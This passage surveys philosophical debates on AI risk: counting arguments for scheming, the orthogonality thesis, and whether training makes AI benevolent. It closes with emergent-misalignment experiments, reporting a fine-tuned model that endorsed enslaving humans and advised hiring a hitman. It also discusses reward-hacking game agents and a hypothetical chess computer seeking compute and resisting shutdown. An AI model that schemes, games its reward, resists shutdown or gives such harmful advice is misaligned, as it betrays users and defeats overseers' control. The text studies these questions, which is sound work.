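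Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about a neural network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. The task has 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. In the experiment they discuss, researchers trained a network on only 992 of the problems. The number of functions that answer those 992 correctly, whatever they answer on the rest, has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that also get most of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should almost certainly have memorized its training problems and failed on new ones, but networks trained on this task do learn to add.

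Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. By rewarding failure on a separate set of problems, the researchers produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. The internal settings of these networks were often quite similar to those that ordinary training finds. Bad networks therefore exist in great numbers near the ordinary ones, but ordinary training still doesn't produce them.

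### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that the parody counts functions, which are complete lists of answers, when it should count the programs or network settings that produce them. Many programs can produce the same answers. For instance, someone can add any amount of irrelevant code to the shortest program that draws a straight line.

Suppose we count the 100-bit programs that fit some data points lying on a line. The rule for the line takes 20 bits and the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs implement it. A program that memorizes the points needs 30 bits to store them and 40 more to specify arbitrary answers everywhere else, which leaves 30 free. There are 2^40 sets of arbitrary answers, with 2^30 programs for each, so 2^70 programs memorize the points. About a thousand times as many programs therefore implement the line as memorize the points, even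 though the memorizing functions outnumber the line by about a trillion to one.

This way of counting favours the simple rule, so the parody no longer works. Hubinger concludes that Belrose and Pope refuted an argument he never made, and that a counting argument over programs could still favour schemers.

He is right that the parody doesn't refute every counting argument. But once we count programs, the number of bad goals no longer matters much, and the argument depends on which goals are simple to specify. This brings back something like Bostrom's claim that a simple goal is easier for an AI to learn. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "what training tends to produce", we can't tell whether a goal is simple just by thinking about it. If it means something else, we need evidence that training favours simplicity in that sense.

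Belrose answered that it is far from obvious that more network settings correspond to schemers than to honest systems. She called the claim empirical and said it could easily turn out to be false. Hubinger said he would be happy to count the settings of real networks, but he didn't think anyone understood those networks well enough to do it effectively. If he is right, nobody can yet calculate the odds of a bad goal by counting settings.

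### Treating possibilities as equally likely

Belrose and Pope attribute the problem to the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a 50% chance.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The question is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

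| How we choose the chord | Probability that it is longer |
| --- | --- |
| Pick two random points on the edge and join them | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord | 1/4 |

Each of the three methods treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer until someone specifies a method. Belrose makes the same complaint about people who call the space of possible minds enormous, and asks how they measured it without an arbitrary choice.

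A commenter on the 2026 post replied that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of the space on almost any measure, unless someone built very specific information into the measure. This is reasonable up to a point. Bertrand's three answers differ, but they only range from 1/4 to 1/2. Similarly, if every sensible measure of goals gave less than one in a million, the choice between them would hardly matter.

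The post's author responded that this is another counting argument, this time about ways of measuring. The author added that, of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would produce something like a blob of brain. Yet evolution readily makes intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. In the author's view, nobody really knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours not killing people the way evolution favours legs. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, though the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers train AI.

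Carlsmith's reply to Belrose and Pope defends a modest use of counting. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to spread our suspicion widely, even though no random process picked the murderer. Carlsmith's preferred argument says only that there are "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer. He accepts that this is not very rigorous, but thinks it should still carry substantial weight when we have little other evidence.

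He also doubts that we can learn much about schemers from success on new problems, because a schemer would give the right answers to those too. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody alone can't support a figure that low, because it only undercuts an argument for expecting scheming.

Carlsmith agrees with them, though, that good evidence about training would quickly outweigh the count. If a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, we might guess that a stranger called Bob ate Chinese food on Saturday. Once we learn that Bob loves Mexican food and hates Chinese food, the number of restaurants hardly matters.

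## Müller and Cannon's argument and the appeal to moral insight

Bostrom's passage relies on a claim about which goals are easy to build in. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument without it:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control. (They call this the singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
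3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Orthogonality is the argument's only premise about goals. Without it, the argument describes a powerful machine that nobody controls, but gives no reason to expect harm from it rather than help. Müller and Cannon explain that the argument needs a premise that the machine is not necessarily ethical, which is very close to weak orthogonality. They use Bostrom's much stronger thesis, but the weak one would support the argument about as well.

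How much the argument establishes depends on what "risk" means. Müller and Cannon point out that a very large loss is worth discussing even if its probability is very small. If "risk" means any probability above zero, weak orthogonality is nearly enough to establish a risk. But a catastrophe argument requires a probability high enough to warrant serious concern, and neither premise establishes how likely the machine is to have a harmful goal.

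Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if we interpret them correctly, but they object to combining them.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think the argument for AI catastrophe fails because the sense of "intelligence" changes between its premises. The same thing happens in this argument: feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Each premise is true in some sense of "light", but the conclusion doesn't follow because the two premises use different senses.

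Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" in the singularity claim to mean human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and reflecting on goals is presumably one of them. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means only the instrumental ability to find means to given ends. The argument is valid only if the word has the same sense throughout.

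In the general sense of intelligence, someone brought up to care only about counting sand could think it over and decide that this was a poor way to live. Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a superintelligence from doing the same, and consider four answers. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able but unwilling to do so, reflect on them without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. They reject all four because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

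If we instead use the instrumental sense, the orthogonality thesis is fine, but the singularity claim becomes doubtful. AlphaGo, a superhuman Go program, is no threat because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has described a chess computer that does become a threat, when it works out that it could win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon reply that such a computer has considered its situation outside the game. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that can widen its view like the general has something close to general intelligence, and they see no reason why it should stop short of considering its own goals.

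They illustrate this with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++" and a list of 14 thoughts. On the standard view, the machine could have the first four thoughts, for example that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill all humans to improve its chances. It could not have the other ten, for example that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing a person hurts them and should therefore be avoided. Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary.

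### The consequence for triviality

If Müller and Cannon are right, critics who call the premise trivial are talking about only one of its readings. Armstrong remarks that "efficiency" would be a better term than "intelligence" for what he has in mind, and on that reading the claim that a very intelligent agent could have bad goals hardly needs a defence. Serious philosophers dispute the other reading, that an agent that reflects on its goals better than any human could still have bad goals. In Müller and Cannon's reconstruction, the obvious reading would add nothing to the argument, because it doesn't apply to the kind of machine that the singularity claim is about. The reading that does apply is the disputed one, so its defenders have to argue for it.

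Müller and Cannon's case against the richer reading applies to Bostrom's thesis, but it is much less effective against weak orthogonality. To refute weak orthogonality, they would have to show that a superintelligence that reflects on its goals always ends up benevolent. Humans sometimes revise their goals, but this shows only that general intelligence doesn't rule revision out. Some people also think hard about politics for years and become fanatics. So weak orthogonality is true at the human level even in the general sense of "intelligence", and anyone who denies it for superintelligence has to explain what changes at higher levels of intelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves allow that a superintelligence might reflect and conclude that human extinction is ethically best, though they don't advocate this view.

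Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to repair the argument. The first adds relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, which would leave a superintelligence nothing to discover by reflecting. They complain that people who warn about AI neither state this assumption nor justify it. The second adds the claim that a machine might see that its goals are wrong without being moved to change them. They think this claim would need a lot of support, and that anyone who provided that support would no longer need orthogonality.

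That last point seems wrong about weak orthogonality. A machine with superb moral insight and no wish to act on it is a highly intelligent agent with non-benevolent goals, so the second repair entails weak orthogonality, as Bostrom's ease premise did. Most defenders choose this repair.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the argument by denying that it needs two kinds of intelligence. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) goes through the four answers that Müller and Cannon reject. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since this follows from the definition of superintelligence. He also agrees that it would act on any revised goals, because an AI's goals are by definition whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals,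 which he thinks may depend on its design.

His main reply is about how an AI would revise its goals. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, its standard is still which choice will produce more paperclips. In most situations, it will therefore keep the old goal.

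There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and offers to create and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across. The paperclip maximizer works out which option leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. Miller and colleagues describe other cases of this sort. Häggström's machine still reasons about paperclips throughout, so he sees only instrumental intelligence at work. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal.

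He then argues that a superintelligence could consider all 14 thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list but might not accept them. The more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. A machine that measures utility only in games of Go won will find this false too, because the number of wins is one of the things held equal.

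This answer takes "utility" to mean games of Go, which Müller and Cannon surely didn't intend. Häggström anticipates the complaint and tries a reading that doesn't depend on the machine's goal. Under that reading, the thought is that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. He says the machine could well conclude that this is true and carry on because it cares about Go and not about pleasure. So the disagreement is about whether recognising that something is wrong would give the machine a motive to avoid it, rather than about what a superintelligence can think.

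The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't look beyond its goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

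### Häggström's reservation about moral realism

The assumption would be false, Häggström thinks, if three philosophical claims were all true in the right form:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are (he calls this moral cognitivism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a strong kind of moral internalism).

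He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three claims are true, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would give up paperclips for whatever morality requires, and most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails. If any of them is false, the machine may never find the moral truth or may ignore it.

Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, so he treats it as a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the probability is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a 30% chance should put the overall probability at 0.7 × 10% = 7%. Häggström stresses that when he calls the risk "nonzero" he doesn't mean tiny. His own estimate for the next hundred years is roughly similar to the 10% suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord. But he defends that figure at length in a separate book, and it couldn't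 be derived from the two premises that Müller and Cannon list.

Zero may also be too low a figure for the case where the Tall Order is true. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would rearrange matter into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that form, so a machine with morally perfect goals could still kill everyone. Bostrom discusses this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggests a compromise in which people might give up almost all of the accessible universe to such a project and keep the Milky Way.

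Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing a superintelligence that revises its goals as moving through the space of possible goals until it settles somewhere. On Bostrom's thesis, it could settle almost anywhere, while on the Tall Order it could settle in only one place. In between, there might be a moderate number of places to settle, and the task for AI designers would then be to start the machine close to a good one. Weak orthogonality would remain true as long as at least one of those places was a non-benevolent goal.

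### Railton on moral and general learning

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a reason to expect good goals that doesn't require the Tall Order. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, a designer couldn't leave moral sensitivity out of an intelligent machine without seriously damaging its general problem-solving ability.

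Much of Railton's evidence comes from child development. Infants can learn only if they start by trusting their own senses and the people around them, and then adjust that trust as they find out who is reliable. By their second year, they spontaneously try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without being promised a reward. Three- and four-year-olds will resist a rule from an adult in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton notes that two-year-olds are about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone. Unlike the chimpanzees, the children work together and share the results, and he thinks this explains much of what human intelligence later achieves.

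Railton also draws on polls of his students at the University of Michigan. In one imaginary case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon to a man across the track, who will step into its path and stop it. In another, you can wave the five workers out of the way, but a sixth person will see the gesture, step onto the track and die. Beckoning and waving each save five people and lead to one death, yet 60% to 70% of the students say you shouldn't beckon, while 70% to 90% say you should wave. Most say they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it, which takes the same understanding of other minds that they use to predict behaviour. He cautions that the polls are hardly controlled experiments.

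The polls and the studies of infants support the idea that moral judgement uses general abilities. That makes it likely that a very intelligent machine could make good moral judgements, but it would still have to care about them. Railton seems aware of the difference. He says that, in place of human empathy, an artificial system would need skill at modelling what others want and also a disposition to give their goals "intrinsic weight", which an expert con artist lacks despite having the skill.

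Railton's evidence about psychopaths is more relevant, because psychopaths lack the disposition. They tend to have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad consequences, even for themselves. This suggests that a lack of moral concern and poor general reasoning occur together in at least one human disorder. But Railton adds that people with Machiavellian personalities can be quite intelligent by conventional measures and can do well in the long run by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community that pools its knowledge is different from being able to build one. That may be true, but a dangerous machine would only have to exploit such a community.

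Railton's argument from cooperation has a similar limit. He thinks its logic applies to agents in general, and that superintelligent machines should be able to see that people are worth more "as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder". He admits this is speculation. People need one another throughout their lives, whereas a machine far more capable than any human might gain more from cooperating with copies of itself.

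Railton doesn't claim that moral concern will appear in machines on its own, either. He proposes that designers give them initial dispositions such as curiosity and default trust, and let them "grow up socially" among people. According to a report on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he has since asked whether artificial systems might be able to develop cognitively and socially as humans and other animals do.

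### From moral truth to moral motives

The argument from moral realism is more ambitious. Dung sets it out as a combination of moral realism and motivational internalism. In its strong form, internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. (Other versions say that the person necessarily has a reason to do it.) The opposite view, externalism, is that a person can sincerely make such a judgement and feel no motivation at all. The argument then runs:

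1. Moral realism is true, so there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. They are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. It would therefore judge that it ought to act as they require.
4. By internalism, it would be motivated to do so.

These premises have substantial support among metaethicists, who study what morality is and whether it is objective. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They were almost evenly split on motivation, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism.

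The argument requires both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 27% of metaethicists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller. Many internalists hold only a conditional version, on which a moral judgement motivates people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not meet the condition.

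The Effective Altruism Forum post that puts the orthogonality thesis at roughly even odds contains a version of this argument. Its author thinks moral realism is 85% likely. To take over the world, the author argues, a superintelligence would have to master mathematics and facts about what is possible or necessary, and the same general ability to reason would reveal moral truths. The author puts the chance that AI will end humanity at 8%, and argues that someone who was 99% sure of disaster should lower that to about 50% if they find these philosophical views plausible.

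The post also mistakenly raises the figure for realism from 85% to 92.5%. Its author reasons that if realism is false, perhaps nothing matters and we can ignore that possibility. The author gives this reasoning a 50% chance of being right, and so halves the remaining 15% to 7.5%. This resembles the cancelling step in Yudkowsky's 1997 argument. At best it is a reason for people to *act* as if realism were true. It can't make a machine more likely to discover moral truths, because if there are none, the machine won't find them. The author should have kept the 85% figure for predicting what a superintelligence will do.

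The author has a better point about imagination. We can imagine someone who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which they reject. Such people even exist, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. Similarly, being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer gives us little reason to expect one. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the thought experiment as a forecast. But the author also grants that a paperclip maximizer may be possible, so the point doesn't challenge weak orthogonality.

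A commenter on the post doubts that moral truths are like truths about what is possible or necessary. False views about possibility may turn out to be incoherent, so careful reasoning could expose them, but false moral views don't seem incoherent. Careful reasoning makes an agent's views more coherent, so an agent that starts with the wrong view may only reach a more coherent version of it. The post's author disagrees, and thinks reasoning can also let us grasp deep truths we had no inkling of. If the commenter is right, step 2 of the argument fails even if realism is true.

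In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) considers it a real possibility that AI will align with people by discovering the same moral values. But she argues that this won't work while people control AI by force, because an autonomous agent will not willingly follow norms that others use to suppress it.

### Dung's replies

Dung draws the argument from entangled abilities from Railton and from Müller and Cannon, and replies that knowing what is right differs from caring about it. The orthogonality thesis is not a claim about moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. Müller and Cannon may well be right that it could reconsider its goals, but it would usually have no motive to change them, for the reason Häggström gives. In a summary of his paper, Dung compares the superintelligence to a footballer who wants his team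 to win. If the footballer came to want something else, he might join the other side, so given what he wants now, the change would be a bad idea.

The obvious objection is that people do change their final goals. Dung suggests that humans' true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since people have starved themselves to death for a cause. He also suggests that machines may differ from humans because of how developers train them. This answer is more promising, but it depends on facts about training.

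His reply to the argument from internalism is stronger. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who understand morality very well but are completely unmoved by it. A professor of moral philosophy, for example, might give excellent ethical advice and never feel any pull to follow it. Strong internalists usually grant that such a professor could exist, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. On their view, when the professor says "I ought to keep my promise", the word "ought" means something like "what other people call obligatory".

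Internalism limits what we may call a moral judgement, and doesn't predict how anyone will behave. Suppose we call someone a "true fan" only if they go to every match. True fans then necessarily go to every match, but we can't get a lazy expert to go by teaching them more about the team. We can only refuse to call them a true fan. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, a strong internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is "not comforting".

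A machine that can't make genuine moral judgements would be no less dangerous if we concluded that it therefore lacks some knowledge and isn't superintelligent. Mitchell's definition of intelligence faces the same problem. The argument would also have to show that a machine can't become very good at planning without acquiring genuine moral judgement, and internalism doesn't support that claim.

### Likely moral, though not necessarily

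Railton's view does provide some support for a claim like that. Dung argues that to undermine orthogonality, someone would have to show that an agent must have certain final goals before it can have or learn certain abilities. He thinks the argument from entangled abilities isn't an attempt to show this, because it rests on a confusion between abilities and goals. That seems unfair to Railton, who says that a disposition to cooperate is as much a part of the human capacity to learn as trust in one's own senses. Railton may be wrong about machines, but he is making the kind of claim Dung asks for.

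Dung recognizes that Railton's conclusion is about what will happen by default. If moral learning and general learning are entangled, a superintelligence would "very likely, although not necessarily" have morally appropriate goals. Dung concedes that this is, strictly speaking, compatible with the orthogonality thesis but would undermine arguments for existential risk.

This concession is important because it lets Railton accept weak orthogonality, and even Bostrom's full thesis, without giving up anything he has argued for. He already expects exceptions, so weak orthogonality alone can't answer him. Dung needs his further claim that an agent with a bad goal will usually have no motive to replace it. Unlike the mere possibility of a paperclip maximizer, this claim is about most cases, so it can count against "very likely".

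Even that claim applies only once the machine has a settled goal to protect. If Railton is right, a machine might acquire some concern for others while it is still learning, before it has such a goal. To answer him, Dung has to rely on his separate argument that reinforcement learning can make a system skilled at pursuing almost any reward.

Suppose an optimist thinks the builders have a 70% chance of giving a superintelligence good goals, and that if they fail, moral insight will correct the bad goals nine times out of ten. The total chance of good goals is then

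0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 97%

If Dung and Häggström are right that insight would almost never correct a bad goal, the optimist should go back to about 70%. Weak orthogonality alone rules out only the view that insight always corrects bad goals, which this optimist never held. The 70% depends on what the builders do and how their training methods work, and none of the arguments about moral insight is a reason to raise or lower it.

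## The expectation that training will make AI benevolent

Someone who gives developers a 70% chance of making a benevolent superintelligence may expect the benevolence to come from how people make AI, rather than from intelligence itself. Companies want products that help their customers, they train those products on an enormous amount of human writing, and they correct bad behaviour when they find it.

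Weak orthogonality doesn't count against this view. Suppose a visitor to a school that breeds and trains guide dogs remarks that clever dogs can be vicious. The school's customers can agree and still trust its dogs, because they never relied on cleverness to make the dogs safe. They would have reason to worry if they learned that the school rewards the wrong behaviour, or that dogs that pass its tests bite people at home.

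The optimist even takes weak orthogonality for granted, because nobody would need to correct a machine's behaviour if intelligence alone guaranteed that it would be good. Removing the premise from the dispute would therefore weaken neither side's case. The optimist's opponent has to show that developers aim at the wrong thing, that training fails to produce what they aim at, or that developers can't tell when it has failed.

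### Process orthogonality

In a critique of the classic arguments for AI risk, Ben Garfinkel separates Bostrom's thesis from what he calls the process orthogonality thesis, the claim that the process of giving a system capabilities and the process of giving it goals are orthogonal. If that were true, a laboratory could finish the intelligence first and choose the goal later, so it might have a brilliant machine before anybody knew how to make it benevolent. Bostrom's hurried programmer, who installs the easiest goal to get the AI working, fits this sequence.

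Garfinkel thinks process orthogonality is false of thermostats, the chess computer Deep Blue, OpenAI Five (which plays the video game Dota 2) and the human brain. He says a system has a goal if it is sometimes useful to think of it as trying to do something. An agent develops through a long series of changes, such as code edits, updates from a learning algorithm, or genetic mutations. If process orthogonality were true, we could sort these changes fairly cleanly into those that affect capabilities and those that affect goals. Garfinkel thinks many changes affect both. For instance, an update that teaches a game-playing program to defend its base improves its play and also gives it a goal.

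He allows for exceptions. Somebody could perhaps insert a minus sign into Deep Blue's code and get a machine that tries to lose at chess, although it would probably be worse at losing than the original was at winning. Faster hardware also improves nearly any system, whatever its goal.

A reader raised several objections. Most of the progress behind Deep Blue came from general advances in computing, the reader suggested, and its programmers supplied the function that evaluates positions afterwards. DeepMind had applied general learning methods to many different Atari games. And psychopaths seem to have very different values from other people without being any worse at achieving their goals. (Railton's evidence about psychopaths casts some doubt on that last example.)

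Garfinkel replied that engineers can reuse general research, but each new agent's goals and capabilities still develop together. This seems right for programs that learn Atari games. The same learning method works for many games, so the method is largely separate from the goal. But a program trained on one game learns skills for winning that game, and swapping the score it tries to maximize doesn't make it an expert at another.

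The reader then tried restricting the claim to final goals. A chess program acquires better instrumental goals as it improves, such as controlling the centre of the board, but its final goal is always to win. Garfinkel doubted that the distinction between instrumental and final goals is sharp enough to support this. He doesn't think there is a definite answer to what all his cat's goals are, or which of them the cat has for their own sake. If he is right, it may also be hard to establish what a trained AI's final goals are, which is a problem for both optimists and pessimists.

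Even if process orthogonality is false, that is only mildly reassuring. Deep Blue's goal and skill developed together, and it still had no concern for people. How reassuring it is depends on which tasks a system learns its skills from. If a system becomes capable by learning to do what its users mean, it will perform badly when it tries to do something else, and its developers will probably notice. But if it becomes capable by making money in a simulated market, it will develop its goals there, and they may have little to do with anyone's welfare.

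Garfinkel does not dispute the orthogonality thesis as people usually formulate it, but he thinks it falls far short of establishing a high level of risk. In a separate exchange, someone who considered the thesis essential to any argument for AI risk agreed that such an argument also needs other assumptions, including that the thesis applies to the way people develop AI. Optimists about training reject this assumption.

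### Scarce data

Belrose gives optimists a more specific reason with her point that some goals are harder to instil because data for them is scarce. She credits the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in a debate with Yudkowsky that the main component of intelligence is "content", the stock of things a mind knows and can do. She argues that this content is far from neutral between values. In her opinion, Yudkowsky overlooks the supply of data because he still thinks of AI as something that people write by hand in a basement.

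This is a good reason not to expect a paperclip maximizer, but not every bad goal is so unusual. A commenter on the online essay *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that models trained on human text are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given that text, meaning any goal a human might have. People have wanted to conquer their neighbours and take revenge on their rivals, and they have written about it at length. Scarcity of data therefore protects us much better from an AI that cares only about staples than from one that behaves like a tyrant.

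Another comment on the essay argues that a system trained to chat will be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to align with power-seeking. The same reasoning implies that alignment will get harder if developers move on to agents that learn to make long-term plans through trial and error. Optimism based on training with human text should therefore weaken as other kinds of training contribute more to a system's abilities.

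Defenders of orthogonality can answer Belrose with a point that a commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* made in 2026. The commenter said that even strong orthogonality concerns what somebody could build from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, not what people will get if they grow a mind or find one through a competitive search, and called it trivially false that every goal is equally likely to emerge from such a search. Yudkowsky's wording supports this reading of orthogonality.

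The reply works, because a shortage of data would not stop someone who understood minds well enough to program one. But it makes the thesis useless against someone who expects training to make AI benevolent. Nobody currently builds AI with that sort of understanding, so we can infer very little about what present methods will produce from what such a builder could do.

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, another online essay, suggests asking whether people could realistically create a general intelligence with a specific goal. This is a better question than the usual one of what goals an existing general intelligence would have. Developers could use the answer to predict the results of different engineering decisions. Optimists about training think that ordinary decisions will usually lead to good results, and we can only test that by looking at what training does.

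### Dung's argument from reinforcement learning

Dung tries to show that current training methods don't tie a system's goals to its abilities. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward from a function that its developers specify, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Dung argues that developers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward function. Even a large model capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximize something as simple as a video game score.

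He also points to systems that became very good at maximizing a badly chosen reward. Programs that play video games often find a way to earn points without playing as the designers intended, such as moving in circles forever. Greater skill made these programs better at collecting points but did not give them the goal the designers had in mind.

Dung admits several limits:

- The reward can't be too sparse, because a system that almost never receives any will have nothing to learn from.
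- A superintelligence must be able to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems, and it is an open question whether developers could train this ability with many different reward functions. If only a few would work, its abilities would put some limits on its goals.
- The argument may not extend to other kinds of training. Some philosophers deny that a system trained purely by supervised learning, in which it learns to reproduce examples, can have goals at all.

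The last limit matters for language models because developers first train them to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning. Dung's argument may describe the later stage well but have little bearing on what a model has already learned from predicting text.

Another gap, which also came up in discussing Bostrom's ease premise, is that a system need not adopt its reward as its final goal. Dung assumes that it does. This is reasonable on his undemanding notion of a goal, since he attributes goals to a system to describe patterns in its behaviour, and the program that moves in circles does behave as if it wanted points. But we can infer little from that about what a superintelligence would do in situations unlike any in its training.

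Even if we ignore these limits, the argument gives someone who trusts developers no reason to stop. If developers can train a capable AI with nearly any reward function, they can train one with a good reward function. Dung acknowledges that his argument doesn't show how hard it is to design an AI with good goals on purpose, and he calls it a strong assumption that this would be very difficult. His examples are more useful against the presumption of benevolence, because they show that a system's skill doesn't correct a mistake in its reward.

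### Yudkowsky and Soares on missing the target

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the assumption that Dung leaves open. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts vast numbers of internal settings until the system's outputs score well, and nobody chooses the resulting preferences or knows how to read them off the settings. Many different preferences could lead to the same good behaviour during training, but might lead to very different behaviour once the AI is much more powerful and has new options.

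Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and this gave people a taste for sweetness. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be related to its training in a similarly indirect way, so that something other than a world full of flourishing people would satisfy those preferences best.

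Unlike the orthogonality thesis, this is an argument about training, so an optimist has to answer it. It plausibly claims that good behaviour in training leaves open what a system will do later. Its further claim, that the system will probably do something disastrous, is harder to support. If the only reason for that claim is that most possible preferences are bad, it has the same weakness as the counting argument. The evolutionary analogy is meant to supply a better reason, but it is a single case, and evolution differs from training in important ways. Natural selection had no intentions, while developers can inspect a system's behaviour, change the training examples and try again. The analogy also shows only a partial failure, since people still eat real food and most of them care about their children.

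*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen, cites the book as a particularly stark statement of the danger but uses evolution to argue for the opposite conclusion. Living things have to feed and repair themselves or they die, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do it. A language model has no such need. It produces text for people and gets its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen thinks it lacks any drive for survival or dominance that could turn it against humanity.

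Heylighen also thinks that training on human text gives a language model values that programmers couldn't specify. Even someone choosing what to buy has to balance price, safety, sustainability, beauty and other considerations, and nobody could list them all and give each the right weight. People rely on many of them without noticing, but a language model picks them up from the way people write. Without them, Heylighen argues, an intelligence would face the frame problem, having to consider an astronomical number of possible consequences with nothing to indicate which ones matter. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis is wrong to suppose that a language model's intelligence can be separated from its values.

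This is a serious reply to anyone who expects training to produce something wholly alien, but it is less convincing as a general argument for safety. A model could learn from people which facts are relevant to a plan without adopting their reasons for making one. A system that gets its goals from prompts can get harmful ones. And if a model absorbs the values in human writing, it absorbs cruelty and fanaticism too. Heylighen seems to accept something like this, since he says the real challenge is to ensure that models intelligently apply the ethical values they have learned. Recent experiments suggest that a small amount of further training can change which values a model applies.

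### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, researchers found that training a language model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways, which they call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reviews the original experiment and adds new ones. In the original experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the reply contained a security flaw with no warning or explanation.

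As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. In another, it recommended hiring a hitman to a user who had complained about her husband.

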